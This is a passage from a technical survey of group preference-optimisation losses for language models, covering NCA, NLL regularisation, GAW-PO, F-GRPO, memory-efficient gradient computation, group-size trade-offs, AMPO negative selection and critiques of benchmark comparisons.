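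In a group, the same interference adds up over all K responses. The change in response i's log-probability is proportional to −Σ_j (∂L/∂u_j) · (g_i·g_j), including j = i. A positive response that resembles several negatives can become less likely even though its own term in the sum is positive.

### NCA scores each response alone

One remedy is to stop comparing responses with each other. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen, He and colleagues proposed alongside InfoNCA in 2024, starts from a guessing game with a single response. Someone draws it from the optimal policy π* or from the reference model, with equal chances, and asks which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from π* is

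π*(y) / [π*(y) + π_ref(y)] = σ(r/α − log Z).

In InfoNCA's game the normaliser Z cancelled, but here it stays, and it fixes the absolute level of each score. The policy gives its own answer to the same question, σ(u). Training maximises the likelihood of the right guesses, which means minimising

−E_π*[log σ(u)] − E_ref[log σ(−u)].

Nobody can sample from π*, but weighting a reference sample by exp(r/α)/Z gives the same average. With the group's mean of exp(r/α) as the estimate of Z, the loss becomes

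L = −Σ [t_i · log σ(u_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−u_i)],  with  t = softmax(r/α).

The derivative is (t_i + 1/K) · σ(u_i) − t_i, which is zero at u_i = log(K · t_i), so each response has its own target score. In the example with α = 1, the targets are 0.47 for A and B, −0.53 for C and −1.53 for D. The differences between these targets equal the differences in reward, as in InfoNCA, but this loss also fixes the absolute values of the scores. The table shows what happens if all four current scores drop by 2.

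| Loss and scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, current scores | +0.135 | −0.203 | +0.050 | +0.018 |
| InfoNCA, all scores 2 lower | +0.135 | −0.203 | +0.050 | +0.018 |
| NCA, current scores | +0.075 | −0.075 | +0.052 | +0.028 |
| NCA, all scores 2 lower | −0.225 | −0.322 | −0.100 | −0.040 |

InfoNCA's derivatives don't change. NCA's all turn negative, so the loss pushes every response back up, the good ones hardest.

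The answer σ(u) is correct only if π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(u) with no normaliser. Since the policy's probabilities sum to one, exp(u) must average 1 over the reference model's responses, a condition called self-normalisation. With β = 1 this holds automatically, because exp(u) is π/π_ref. With a smaller β, the policy generally cannot reach NCA's targets. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and their targets are exp(u) = 1.5 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the first response's probability would have to rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, which is impossible. Chen, He and colleagues used β = 0.1 or less in their main experiments, so the proof that NCA converges to π* doesn't strictly cover those experiments.

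NCA protects against declining likelihood, but its targets are relative to the group, because Z is estimated from it. If all four responses are equally bad, each target is zero and the loss holds them at their reference probabilities, just as it would if all four were excellent and equally good.

For a single pair with no reward values, the NCA loss is −log σ(u_w) − ½ log σ(−u_w) − ½ log σ(−u_l). It is minimised over the winner's score u_w at log 2, and it keeps falling as the loser's score u_l decreases. Chen, He and colleagues compared this version with DPO on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. For the larger Mixtral 8×7B, the average fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO but rose to 57.9 with NCA. The probability of the preferred responses rose under NCA and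 fell under DPO.

Over 85% of the smaller model's improvement came from two sets of simple word problems, so the improvement is less broad than the average suggests. On general instructions with four responses per prompt, NCA had no clear advantage over InfoNCA (7.52 against 7.63 on MT-Bench). The DPO baseline also had no other protection against good responses becoming less likely, although a simpler method than NCA exists for this.

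### The NLL term

The simpler protection is to keep the relative loss and add a negative log-likelihood on the positives:

L_total = L − λ · (1/m) · Σ log π(y_i) / |y_i|,

where m is the number of positives, |y_i| is a response's length in tokens and λ sets the term's strength. If every positive's log-probability falls by 0.1 per token, the added term rises by 0.1λ, so a common fall is no longer free.

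The NLL term also keeps raising the winner's log-probability when the preference loss has little effect. Leng and colleagues used λ = 1 and averaged over tokens in both the NLL term and the scores' log-probability ratios. For a single pair with equal scores and β = 2, the preference loss and the NLL term each have a derivative of −1 with respect to the winner's average log-probability per token, so they push it up equally. Once the winner's score is 3 higher than the loser's, the preference loss's derivative is only −0.09, while the NLL term's is still −1.

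Their ablation compares runs with and without the term at β = 2. The table gives the average over all benchmarks at the last training step. Before training, the averages were 27.9 for Gemma-3-4B and 39.0 for OLMo-3-7B.

| Loss | Gemma, no NLL | Gemma, NLL | OLMo, no NLL | OLMo, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair (DPO) | 24.1 | 31.3 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Mean margin | 8.6 | 29.7 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| Set-level (MPO) | 15.6 | 30.3 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
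| All pairs | 17.5 | 30.2 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| One against many | 16.4 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

Without the NLL term, every group loss left both models far worse than before training, whereas with it every loss improved both. Choosing the best β and checkpoint for the runs with the term brought Gemma's averages to about 32. The OLMo runs without the term did well at first, reaching averages between 42.2 and 46.1 after 200 or 300 of the 1,139 steps, but collapsed later. Early stopping would have avoided the collapse but not matched the runs with the term.

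Single-pair DPO did much less damage. Leng and colleagues found that group losses build larger margins than random-pair DPO at the same β, so group losses may simply push the policy further in the same number of steps. A larger β might then have prevented some of the damage, but Leng and colleagues ran the offline ablation only at β = 2.

When the policy generated its own groups of mathematics solutions, the NLL term mattered less. It raised the best checkpoint's average by 0.7 to 3.2 points across the five losses.

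Imitation alone does not explain these results. Training OLMo-3-7B only on the positives gave an average of 42.7, well below the group losses with the NLL term. It also lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 80.6% to 73.4%. The positives came from other models, and comparing them with negatives seems to offset the harm of copying them indiscriminately.

An NLL term can also recover most of the performance lost when a loss has no reference model. When Chen, He and colleagues replaced InfoNCA's scores with plain log-probabilities, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65, below the 6.45 of the model before training. Adding an NLL term raised it to 7.15.

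### Sparing what good and bad responses share

A wrong solution may contain correct arithmetic and sensible formatting, and DPO lowers the probability of all of it. The NLL term counteracts the resulting interference, whereas Dutulescu and colleagues try to prevent it by reducing the penalty on tokens in the rejected response that the chosen one also needs.

Their method, GAW-PO, computes the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and takes its dot product with two other gradients, that of the chosen response in the same pair and the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger product is the token's alignment, s_t. A large positive value means that penalising the token would undo some of what the chosen response teaches. The token's weight in the DPO loss is then

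w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|),

where the maximum covers all tokens in the same response. Full gradients would be too expensive, so a small adapter attached to the frozen starting model stands in for the whole network. For 209,000 pairs, the weights took 63 GPU-hours, against 40 for a training run, but later runs can reuse them.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a list of drug combinations and nothing else. The rejected answer copies the drug names correctly, and these get low weights. The opening marker of a code block, which the instructions rule out, gets a high weight.

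The formula limits the weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most harmful token keeps at most 73% of its DPO penalty. The average weight is 0.489, which roughly halves the loser's penalty. This helps even without selecting tokens, because when both scores fall by the same amount, the weighted margin shrinks and the loss rises. In the earlier numerical example, the winner's change would be 1 − 0.489 × 1.6 = +0.22 instead of −0.6.

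Dutulescu and colleagues tested for this with OLMo-3-7B. At β = 0.002, an aggressive setting, ordinary DPO lost almost all its performance on 11 benchmarks. GAW-PO averaged 47.8, a uniform weight of 0.489 averaged 45.7, and random weights averaged 44.5. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came from the smaller penalty. Choosing the tokens added about two points over the uniform weight, and more than half of that gain came from a single coding benchmark. At the more usual β = 0.1, GAW-PO led DPO by 42.0 to 41.0, but it used a learning rate five times as high, so the lead is hard to interpret.

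One average direction may be too crude for a varied dataset, so they also clustered the chosen responses' gradients and protected a token if it aligned with any cluster's average. This hardly improved the results. Two clusters gave 46.6, and four and eight both gave 47.9, compared with 47.8 for the single average. The method did use the extra directions, since with eight clusters a cluster direction, rather than the paired response, determined the alignment of 47% of tokens, up from 21% with one average.

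These are benchmark scores, and *GAW-PO* does not report whether the chosen responses' probabilities stopped falling. The method works on pairs, and the natural extension to groups would be to compare each negative's tokens with every positive for the same prompt.

### What the optimum does for variety

A policy can give correct answers a high total probability while making most of them very unlikely. Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A a probability of 4.5% and correct answer B 0.5%, and all other answers are wrong. If the KL-regularised optimum answers correctly 90% of the time, it gives A 81% and B 9%, which keeps the reference model's ratio of nine to one. Both answers become 18 times as likely as they were under the reference model.

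So a policy that ends with A at 89.9% and B at 0.1% has moved away from the optimum, although its accuracy is the same. The set-level loss can cause this because its gradient raises the most likely positive more than the others. The NLL term counteracts this by weighting every positive equally per token. Used alone on a model with enough capacity, it would move positives of equal length towards equal probabilities, which is more variety than the optimum has.

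### How sampling favours common answers

Policies that train on their own samples have a further problem, since an answer has to turn up in the group to be rewarded. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often training proceeds without a given rare answer. Let p be the policy's chance of a correct response and q the chance of the rare correct answer. The probability that none of K samples is the rare answer is (1 − q)^K. This includes groups where all responses are correct or all are wrong, which give GRPO no gradient. Subtracting those leaves

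(1 − q)^K − (p − q)^K − (1 − p)^K.

For a policy that is right half the time and gives the rare answer 5% of the time, the results are:

| Group size K | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an update without the rare answer | 45% | 71% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |

Groups of intermediate size, such as four or eight, are the most likely to produce an update that misses the rare answer, because groups of two often produce no update and groups of 64 usually contain the rare answer. Among groups that do produce an update, the share that misses the rare answer falls steadily with size, from 90% at two samples to 66% at eight.

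A correct answer that is missing from the sampled group can lose probability even if the update doesn't change its weight directly. Suppose correct answers A and B have probabilities of 40% and 10%, wrong answers have the other 50%, and the group contains A and wrong answers but not B. An update that multiplies A's weight by e^0.5 and the wrong answers' weights by e^−0.5 before renormalising raises the total probability of correct answers from 50% to 71%, but lowers B's from 10% to 9.4%. If A had started at 10% and wrong answers at 80%, the same update would have raised B to 13.3%, because the wrong answers' total weight would have fallen by more than A's rose. Missing correct answers therefore tend to lose probability on prompts that the policy already solves often.

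Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with a policy that chooses among 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 are correct. The correct ones start with 63% of the probability in total, spread almost evenly. To see whether individual correct actions survive, they measure the retained mass,

1 − Σ max(0, π_start(a) − π_now(a)) / Σ π_start(a),

with both sums over the correct actions. One action's gain can't make up for another's loss. In the case above, where B fell by 0.6 points out of an initial 50, the retained mass is 98.8%.

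Over 1,000 steps, the total probability of correct actions rose at every group size from 2 to 131,072. The retained mass stayed high for very small and very large groups but collapsed at intermediate sizes, where the policy became accurate by concentrating on a small fraction of the 10,000 correct actions. Only the largest group, which has more samples than there are actions, kept the retained mass close to 100% throughout. The sizes at which the collapse begins and ends depend on the starting distribution, so they don't carry over to language models.

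### Turning down the easy prompts

The remedy in *F-GRPO* is to multiply all of a group's advantages by

(1 − share correct)^γ.

With γ = 0.5, a group of eight keeps 94% of its usual signal if one response is correct and 35% if seven are. In large groups, the multiplier changes GRPO's weight on a prompt from 1/√(p(1 − p)) to 1/√p, which no longer rises as the policy nears a perfect pass rate. Because every response in a group gets the same multiplier, the method cannot give a rare correct answer extra reward. It only weakens the updates that are most likely to reduce that answer's probability.

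The table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how much the negative log-likelihood rose on a fixed set of correct solutions that had very low probability under the starting model, so lower is better.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
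| GRPO, K = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, K = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, K = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, K = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |
| GRPO, K = 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | – |
| GRPO, K = 8, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | – |

As in the simulation, the middle group sizes do worst. F-GRPO with eight samples roughly matches GRPO with 32, but its pass@256 only returns to the level of the untrained model. Simply lowering GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's smaller average update achieves most of that recovery, with a pass@256 of 69.2. The main GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in their objective favoured preserving the ratios between correct answers. Restoring the penalty raises pass@256 above F-GRPO's but lowers pass@1.

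The weighting raised pass@256 on mathematics by 0.3 to 8.1 points in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods (GRPO and two variants that limit updates differently). It never lowered average pass@1. Plyusov and colleagues reported the best of three values of γ for each combination, an advantage the baselines didn't have.

More direct evidence of variety comes from 97 prompts for which the starting model had produced at least 100 different correct solutions. For 89 of the prompts, the five least likely of these solutions had a higher combined probability under F-GRPO than under GRPO. Their share of the total probability of the collected correct solutions was also higher for 77 prompts, so F-GRPO spread probability more evenly among correct solutions.

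### What to monitor

Neither failure is visible in the margin or the training loss. Likelihood decline can be detected by tracking the log-probability of the positives relative to the reference model, separately from that of the negatives. An average over positives can hide one whose log-probability has collapsed, so the lowest values are worth checking too.

If the policy samples its own groups, those samples can't show which responses it has stopped producing. Measuring the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of correct solutions, collected from the reference model before training and including some unlikely ones, can reveal whether good responses have become less likely or less varied. But these probabilities depend on exact wording, so a policy that merely changes its formatting lowers them even if it can still solve the problem.

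Pass@k shows whether a correct answer is still within reach. Given n samples with c correct, the standard unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 79%. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls below the starting model's, the policy has given up some problems it could occasionally solve.

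A drop in pass@k need not mean that a policy has lost alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small model on mazes and accepted only one path for each. With GRPO, pass@k still often dropped early in training, although no maze had a second accepted answer. Conversely, a policy that solves a problem half the time has the same pass@k whether it uses one method or five.

Only a count of distinct correct answers distinguishes those two policies. Comparing texts overstates variety because paraphrases count as different. Plyusov and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1 rate how much the mathematical approach varied within sets of eight correct solutions. F-GRPO's solutions were rated more varied than GRPO's on all four benchmarks they judged, though two of these had fewer than ten usable problems. Fixing the set size also matters, because a more accurate policy produces more correct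 samples and would show more distinct ones simply by having more to count.

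## Group size, selection and memory

The all-pairs loss raises or lowers B's score by an amount that depends on the scores of C and D. Most of the losses covered so far couple the responses in this way, so training on a group takes a lot of resources, mainly memory.

### Why a group fills the memory

A forward pass through the network computes a response's log-probability. The backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using intermediate values (activations) from the forward pass. With a group loss, no backward pass can start until every response has a score, so a simple implementation keeps the whole group's activations in memory until then.

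Training on groups of long responses takes a lot of memory. Leng and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens for the prompt and 8,192 for each response. A typical model with seven billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 values per token in each layer. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only each layer's input and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Even so, at two bytes per value, one full-length response and its prompt need 2.7 GB, and a group of 16 needs 43 GB. The parameters, gradients and optimiser state also have to fit on the same hardware.

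A few losses avoid the problem. NCA's derivative for a response depends only on the rewards and that response's own score, so the backward pass for each response can run as soon as it has been scored. The NLL term also allows this.

### The coefficient method

GroupDPO gets around the coupling by computing the derivatives first. At each training step:

1. Run a forward pass on every response without storing activations, and compute the scores u_i.
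2. Put the scores into the formula for the loss's derivative. This gives one number per response, the coefficient c_i = ∂L/∂u_i.
3. Run each response through the network again, this time storing activations, and backpropagate c_i · u_i with c_i held constant. Add the result to a running total, discard the activations and go on to the next response.
4. Update the parameters once, using the total.

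The derivatives in the earlier tables are these coefficients. A batch with several groups divides each coefficient by the number of groups.

To see why the gradient is right, write θ for the model's parameters. The group loss depends on θ only through the scores, so by the chain rule its gradient is

∇L = Σ_i (∂L/∂u_i) · ∇u_i.

The method instead differentiates the weighted sum Σ c_i · u_i. Since the coefficients are constants, its gradient is Σ c_i · ∇u_i. This equals the gradient of L when each c_i equals ∂L/∂u_i at the current θ. Each ∇u_i involves only one response, so the backward passes can run separately.

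The weighted sum has the same gradient as the all-pairs loss but a different value (−0.19 rather than 0.36 in the example), so a training curve should show the loss from the first pass. The second derivatives also differ, and Leng and colleagues warn that optimisers that use them may behave differently. The two forward passes must produce the same outputs, so dropout has to be off or use the same random mask in both.

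### Why old coefficients don't work

Each update changes the scores, and so changes the correct coefficients. If B's score rises from 0 to 3 while the others stay the same, its all-pairs derivative shrinks from −0.192 to −0.016, so the old coefficient would push B up 12 times too hard. With fixed coefficients the weighted sum has no minimum, so minimising it would keep raising the scores of A and B and lowering those of C and D forever, much like the unweighted version of DPO that produced long strings of the word "when".

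This matters most when training makes several updates on one batch of samples. In their online runs, Leng and colleagues split each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 64, which gives eight updates. Coefficients computed at sampling time would be out of date by the second update.

A check of the method against the joint version used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, random tokens, four losses and group sizes of 2, 4 and 8. At the first step, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was mostly above 0.98 and never below 0.96. In exact arithmetic it would be 1. The paper attributes the gap to 16-bit rounding and batching order, and the gap didn't grow steadily with group size. The check ran for ten steps on random text, so it tests the code rather than a full training run.

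*Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (2021) introduced the same three passes before GroupDPO did, in a method called gradient caching for networks that turn texts into vectors. The loss for these networks depends on every coordinate of a vector, so gradient caching stores a whole gradient vector per example, while GroupDPO stores one number. *AFMRL* (2026) still uses gradient caching to train a model of product images and descriptions on very large batches.

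### Time against memory

A third option is to process every positive–negative pair, one pair at a time. This keeps only two responses in memory at once, but the network processes each response again for every pair it belongs to. A balanced group of 16 has 8 · 8 = 64 pairs, which requires 128 forward and 128 backward passes.

The table counts the policy's passes for such a group. The last column is an estimate that assumes a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and checkpointing adds one more forward pass.

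| Version | Forward passes | Backward passes | Responses in memory | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Pair-expanded | 128 | 128 | 2 | 8 |
| Coefficients | 32 | 16 | 1 | 1.25 |

The computation in the pair-expanded version grows with the square of the group size. The coefficient method also handles 64 pairs when it computes the all-pairs derivatives, but this is arithmetic on 16 numbers and takes almost no time. For a single pair, the coefficient method adds overhead with no useful benefit, because the joint version needs only two responses in memory.

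Consistent with this, Leng and colleagues measured the time and memory used by the three versions of the all-pairs loss on one 80 GB H100 GPU, using 4-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models with checkpointing on. The joint version used more memory as group size increased, until it ran out, and none of the group losses in their main experiments fit in memory when computed this way. The pair-expanded version kept memory use fairly steady but became much slower. The coefficient method's memory use stayed almost flat, with a modest increase in time. Processing several responses together in step 3 is faster but uses correspondingly more memory.

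### How many responses to train on

Memory no longer limits the group size, but larger groups must improve results enough to justify the extra computation. Leng and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on groups of different sizes, always with the NLL term. With two responses, all four group losses reduce to DPO, so the first row of the table gives DPO's result at each column's β. The figures are averages over all benchmarks, from the better of the reported checkpoints.

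| Responses per prompt | Mean margin, β = 15 | Set-level, β = 5 | All pairs, β = 2 | One against many, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

Increasing the group size from two responses to eight added between 3.2 and 6.5 points. Increasing it from eight to sixteen added at most 1.4 points, and one loss function scored lower.

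Tuning β for groups of 16 and choosing the pairs in the first row at random both inflate the early gains. β = 15 works poorly for a single pair. With the best β for each group size, the mean margin's total gain from 2 to 16 responses is 2.7 points instead of 7.9. DPO on the best and worst responses, rather than a random pair, reached 50.5, about the same as the all-pairs loss with four responses.

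The runs being compared also had different sampling budgets. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, expresses this budget as the product of prompts per update, responses per prompt and the number of updates. Every OLMo run had 1,139 updates, so the runs with 16 responses per prompt processed eight times as many responses as those with two. The table shows what extra responses add when the prompts stay the same, but not that they are the best use of a fixed budget.

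Gupta and colleagues saw a similar rise with MPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own samples, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 increased steadily as they went from two responses per prompt to eight. They didn't test larger groups, so their results aren't evidence for or against the plateau.

### Equal time and equal data

The other two comparisons by Gupta and colleagues are fairer. In the first, they gave MPO and DPO the same training time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. MPO takes longer per step, so it got through fewer prompts, yet it was ahead at every point they checked. They counted only training time, which is reasonable when the pipeline samples and scores several responses per prompt anyway, as theirs does, because DPO then discards responses that have already been generated. If a developer would otherwise sample only two, the time spent generating the extra responses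 should count too.

In the second comparison, which varied the amount of data, MPO with 25% of the prompts had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with 50%. The paper presents this as evidence that, for an equal number of trained responses, it is better to have more responses per prompt than more prompts. However, the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, and it changes the loss as well as the data. A cleaner test would keep the loss fixed and trade prompts for responses per prompt.

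Theory points the other way, at least at first. For an average over N prompts with K independent responses each, the variance is

σ_p²/N + σ_r²/(N·K),

where σ_p² is the variance between prompts and σ_r² the variance between responses to the same prompt. If the budget fixes the total N·K, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when K is 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from an error bound: when all responses cost the same, spend the budget on prompts.

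But responses don't all cost the same. The model has to read a new prompt before it can answer, and further responses can reuse that work. If reading a prompt costs c_p and generating a response costs c_r, the variance is lowest at

K = (σ_r/σ_p) · √(c_p/c_r).

When σ_r is twice σ_p, this gives K = 1 if reading the prompt takes a quarter as much compute as generating a response, and K = 4 if the prompt is a long document that takes four times as much.

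The formula also assumes that a single response is useful, whereas a preference loss needs a positive and a negative. For a fixed number of samples, larger groups give usable pairs on fewer prompts but more comparisons from each. If the policy solves each prompt 10% of the time and the budget is 1,600 samples, sampling in pairs gives about 144 prompts with one correct and one incorrect response. Groups of eight give about 114 prompts with both kinds of response and about nine comparisons each, and groups of 16 give about 81 prompts with about 27 comparisons each. Group size also affects how much variety survives when the policy trains on its own samples. In the experiments described earlier, intermediate sizes preserved the least.

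### Sampling more than you train on

The number of responses sampled and the number trained on are separate choices. Gupta and colleagues sampled five per prompt in their on-policy runs and trained on the top two and bottom two.

Sampling more responses can improve the positives without enlarging the group. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of five samples averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.9, and the best of 200 averages 2.7. But in best-against-worst pairs, the loser also becomes more extreme, so Xiao and colleagues take the highest-reward response among all n samples as the winner and the lowest among only five random ones as the loser. Results then improved with n up to a point, whereas results with the usual pairs had stalled or declined. They describe the lowest of five as an approximation of a loser two standard deviations below the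 mean. It is only 1.2 below on average, but their results were nearly as good with a loser one standard deviation below the mean as with one two below.

Reinforcement learning researchers also generate more responses than they train on, but here the aim is to save time on updates. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that update time grew much faster than generation time as the number of responses per prompt rose. It uses a rule from *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025), under which n responses are generated and the model trains on the subset of m whose rewards have the largest variance.

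The subset with the highest variance always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest. If one chosen reward changes and the others stay fixed, the variance increases as that reward moves away from the average of the others. Replacing a response with one whose reward is further from that average on the same side therefore never lowers the variance. In the example, the best three responses are A, B and D, so C is dropped. When rewards only mark responses as right or wrong, the rule selects half right and half wrong responses if there are enough of both.

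*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a method of this kind reached peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. It saves time only in the update, because the discarded responses still have to be generated. The rule also selects responses by reward alone, so from a pool of hundreds it would pick the worst samples, which worked poorly as rejected responses in DPO.

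### AMPO: choosing negatives by coverage

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, look at the content of the responses as well. If the ten worst samples are nearly the same refusal, training on all ten adds little, and a slightly better but quite different mistake goes uncorrected. AMPO samples 32 responses per prompt, takes the one with the highest reward as the only positive, and picks k negatives from the rest. It compares three rules:

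- BottomK takes the k lowest rewards.
- Coreset converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into k clusters and takes the lowest reward in each.
- Opt-Select picks the set S of k negatives that minimises Σ w_i · min_{j∈S} d_ij. Here d_ij is the distance between the vectors of responses i and j, and w_i = exp(r̄ − r_i), with r̄ the mean reward, gives bad responses more weight.

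Opt-Select assumes that if the policy's probability for response j falls to zero, its probability for response i can be at most a constant times d_ij. Choosing negatives near many bad responses should therefore suppress all of them. Finding the best set of negatives exactly is an integer programming problem. A faster search swaps one negative at a time until no swap helps, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the resulting set's objective value is at most five times the minimum.

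The proof that Opt-Select's negatives maximise the expected reward assumes that the single positive is exempt from the limit, so its probability can reach 1. But a policy that always gives that response satisfies every constraint and earns the highest possible expected reward, whatever the negatives are. Every choice of negatives therefore allows the same maximum, so the theorem is no reason to prefer Opt-Select's.

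Using a single positive also causes a practical problem, because every other good response can be selected as a negative. Suppose A is the positive, B is equally good, k is 2, and the four responses lie on a line with A at 0, B at 4, C at 9 and D at 10. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the objective that Opt-Select minimises is 9.6 for C and D and 3.9 for B and D. Opt-Select therefore takes B and D, and the policy learns to avoid B even though it is as good as A. Coreset makes the same choice, since B forms a cluster of its own. BottomK, the crudest rule, avoids this mistake by taking C and D.

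The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct nevertheless favour coverage. The baseline applies SimPO, a pairwise loss without a reference model, to the best and worst responses.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Best against worst (SimPO) | 47.6% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| BottomK | 50.8% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
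| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

The fair test of selection is to compare Coreset with BottomK, which uses the same loss. Coreset leads by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but this could be chance, since the standard errors that Gupta and colleagues report for MPO on that benchmark are about 1.4 points per model. Its 4.1-point lead on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, is better evidence. Opt-Select, which has an elaborate theoretical justification, scored lower than simple clustering on all three benchmarks.

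An appendix to *AMPO* suggests exempting several top responses instead of one, but the experiments use only one positive. A developer could get much of the same protection by setting aside every response above a reward threshold before clustering the rest. Those set aside can then serve as extra positives in a one-against-many loss, which doesn't make them compete with one another.

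## What controlled comparisons found

An experiment can show that a loss improves results only if the starting model, responses and tuning effort are the same for every loss compared. Three comparisons of group losses, published between 2024 and 2026, control these factors to different degrees.

### InfoNCA's test on four responses

Chen, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses per prompt. Their DPO baseline paired the top-rated response with one of the other three, chosen at random. Two other baselines used all four responses. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, and people compared each model's answers with those of the DPO baseline.

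| Training | MT-Bench | Wins against DPO, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | – |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 59.4% |

GPT-4's verdicts on the second row conflict with those of the human judges. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings in the training data, so its scores may favour models that learned its preferences. The human verdicts are independent of GPT-4, but there are few of them. All the win rates are multiples of 1/160, which fits one verdict for each of the two turns in MT-Bench's 80 conversations. If so, the standard error is about four percentage points, and InfoNCA's 56.9% could be due to chance.

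InfoNCA runs that differed only in the number of responses give a cleaner result. The MT-Bench score was 7.38 with two responses, 7.59 with three and 7.63 with four, so the extra responses seem to account for most of the lead over DPO. The soft labels can't account for much of it, because the default temperature α was 0.01 for ratings out of ten, which makes a response's target share e⁵⁰ times as large if it is rated half a point higher. InfoNCA was therefore almost a softmax loss with a single winner, except when several responses tied for the top rating.

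### MPO's offline table

Gupta and colleagues later ran several losses on the same dataset, starting from two fine-tuned base models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, both in per cent.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
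| DPO, all six pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| Best response against the rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |

InfoNCA did worse than DPO in all four columns, but on MT-Bench with Mistral it led DPO by 7.0 to 6.7, almost the same lead as in the earlier test. The results of the two experiments therefore agree on the benchmark they share, and which loss looks better depends on the benchmark.

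MPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.8 points with Mistral and 1.5 with Llama, not much more than the typical standard error of about 1.4 points per model. The sampling temperature affects the score about as much as the loss does. MPO's score with Mistral rose to about 20.5% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. MPO still led DPO at every temperature tested.

The last two rows are more informative about equally good responses. "Best response against the rest" treats every other response as a negative, including good ones, so in the example group it would push B's probability down. MPO treats responses with above-average ratings as positives. Both losses use the same four responses, and MPO scores higher in all four columns, by 1.1 to 3.2 points. This is fairly direct evidence that treating good responses as negatives lowers scores.

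Training on all six pairs also compares good responses with one another. It did worse than training on a single pair in every column here and had no clear benefit in the 2024 test.

### MPO's borrowed baselines

MPO's strongest results come from models trained on their own samples. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.0% with MPO and 40.3% with DPO, while Mistral scored 28.2% with MPO and 26.8% with DPO.

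Gupta and colleagues copied the baseline results, including that DPO model's, from the paper that introduced SimPO, but scored their own samples with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The SimPO paper came out in May 2024, two months before Meta released Llama 3.1, so a different reward model almost certainly labelled the baselines' data. A better reward model could produce much of the lead, regardless of the loss used. In the AMPO experiments, SimPO trained on pairs of the best and worst responses brought the same Llama model to 47.6%, though with 32 samples per prompt instead of five.

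The comparison over three rounds of training has the same problem. MPO finished at 53.8% and SPPO, a pairwise method, at 38.8%, but the baseline scores come from the SPPO paper.

### How GroupDPO set up its comparison

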